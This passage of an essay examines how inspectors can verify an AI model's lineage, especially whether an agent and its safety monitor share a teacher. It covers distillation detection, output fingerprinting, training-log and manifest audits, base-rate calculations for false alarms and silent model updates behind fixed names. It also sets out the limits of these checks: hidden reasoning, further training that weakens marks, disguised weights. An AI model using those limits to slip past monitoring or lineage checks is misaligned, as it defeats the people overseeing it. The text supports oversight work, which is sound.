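The method did better on seven public models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. It identified R1 as the teacher of six, and when the researchers removed R1 from the candidates, it named no other model as the teacher. But when they hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method never picked R1. Many companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outsiders often couldn't run this test on those models. An inspector inside a company that made both the agent and the monitor could, because the company has the full text.

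Rawat and colleagues studied students with a single teacher, but real models may have several. A teacher that only supplied labels would probably leave even less of a trace.

Another approach is to train comparison models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They identified every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level, but the study was preliminary and used one teacher and one small student model.

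Detection is easier if the developer marks the teacher's outputs in advance. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrote a teacher's reasoning so that students picked up a hidden signature, which the researchers could detect with essentially no false alarms. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, chose the teacher's words so that a student learns the mark with little loss in answer quality. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites earlier work that detected marked data even when it made up only 1% of a training set. But further training can weaken these marks, and they can't help with outputs that a company collected before the marking began.

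### With the company's records

Behaviour is such weak evidence of distillation that an inspector who wants to know about a model's teachers will usually need records. Training logs are the best place to start. They should include the name of the file that supplied the starting weights, and the first few loss values help show whether those weights were random. A model with random weights gives almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 128,000 possible tokens its loss starts near ln(128,000) ≈ 11.8. A run that starts near 2 almost certainly began from a trained model, even if the lineage report doesn't list one.

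A data manifest lists the files used in training and where they came from. The inspector can compare it with the log. If the manifest lists 40 million examples and the log shows that the model trained on 55 million different ones, 15 million have no stated source. Bills from other AI companies can also reveal a teacher model that the manifest leaves out.

Interviews can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. An engineer may remember that a contractor used a chatbot to label transcripts, or that the team copied a dataset from an older project. Interviewing engineers separately makes it harder for them to agree on a convenient story.

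Records can be incomplete or false, so the inspector should test some of them against the model. If the company kept intermediate versions of the model, the inspector can repeat a short stretch of training from one version and check whether it produces the next. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on, so what a descendant has memorized should reflect the order of its ancestor's training data. A developer could disclose only part of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, and let a third party run the test. The test requires either a lot of text from the suspected model or several retrained models.

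### What a positive result justifies

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few reports are wrong. Suppose companies report 1,000 pairs as unrelated, but 20 of them are related. A test that finds 90% of related pairs and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones would flag 18 of the 20 related pairs and 49 of the 980 unrelated pairs. Only 18 of the 67 flagged pairs, or 27%, would be related.

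In general, if a share b of the pairs is related, the test finds a share t of those and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

| Test | Related pairs flagged | Unrelated pairs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Finds 87.8%, wrongly flags 1% (the rates in *Stemma*) | about 18 | about 10 | 64% |
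| The first test, then a weight test of every flagged pair | up to 18 | close to 0 | close to 100% |

The last row assumes that nobody has disguised the weights. Adding a second query test would help less than its error rate suggests, because two models that are similar for reasons other than shared lineage could falsely match on both tests.

A regulator therefore shouldn't fine a company because of one query test. If the test flags a model, the regulator should request records, then test the weights if the records don't settle the question. Fines should depend on what the company knew, since a customer that unknowingly repeated a supplier's false answer hasn't lied. The rule also needs a penalty for refusing access, because otherwise a company with something to hide would withhold the weights.

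Some false alarms are still useful for oversight. If a monitor and an agent make the same unusual mistakes but have no common ancestor, the regulator could ask for a joint-failure test without accusing anyone of filing a false report.

A negative result is more reliable in this example, since only 2 of the 933 cleared pairs would be related. But most of that reliability comes from assuming that 98% of the reports were true. It would also disappear if the companies that filed false reports were the most likely to disguise their models.

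Weak detection matters most for distillation, where companies have the strongest reason to stay silent. If inspectors checked a tenth of models and detected 13 of every 19 cases, a company that stayed silent would have about a 7% chance of being caught. In the earlier safe-harbour example, exposure cost the company $10 million and an honest report had a 5% chance of leaking. Without a safe harbour, honesty would be cheaper only if exposure and the fine together cost more than about $146 million, which requires a fine of more than about $136 million. With a safe harbour, a fine of about $7.3 million would be enough.

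### Whether the model in use is the one in the report

An accurate report is of little use if the company has since replaced the model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether outsiders can connect published safety tests to the models that customers actually use. They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek:

| What the company does | Companies |
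|---|---|
| Offers model names with a date or version | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

Only Anthropic named the tested version, and even then some results came from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 used the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but didn't connect them to the version dated 7 August 2025 that customers could request. One person did the study's scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only what companies disclose publicly, so it doesn't show that any company secretly swapped a model after testing it.

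A lineage report should give a fixed version of the model, never just a general name, because the model behind a name can change. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek moved it through ten documented releases. A company that listed "deepseek-chat" as its monitor could have been wrong about the version within weeks of filing its report. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running, so an evaluator who grades answers through a chatbot's website can't report the version.

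Even when a version has a fixed name, customers have to trust the provider not to change the model behind it. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, offers stronger evidence by identifying each version with a hash of its contents, so a customer can check later that the version is identical to the one it tested. A developer that runs its own monitor could similarly have its software log the hash of the monitor's weights with every review. An on-site inspector could then compare the log with the lineage report.

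Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to act after three kinds of change. A large change in capabilities would require new safety tests, a measurable shift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component, such as the system prompt or the software that routes requests, would require disclosure. Component changes matter for lineage because new routing could send an agent's transcripts to a different monitor without changing either model's weights.

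Customers can't report changes they don't know about, so a lineage rule should require providers to notify them when a model's lineage changes. Customers could also put the same few hundred questions to a rented monitor every week and ask the provider about any sudden shift in its answers. At present this could breach their contracts, because six of the nine companies forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, and a lineage rule would need to extend that protection to inspectors and to customers checking their own monitors.
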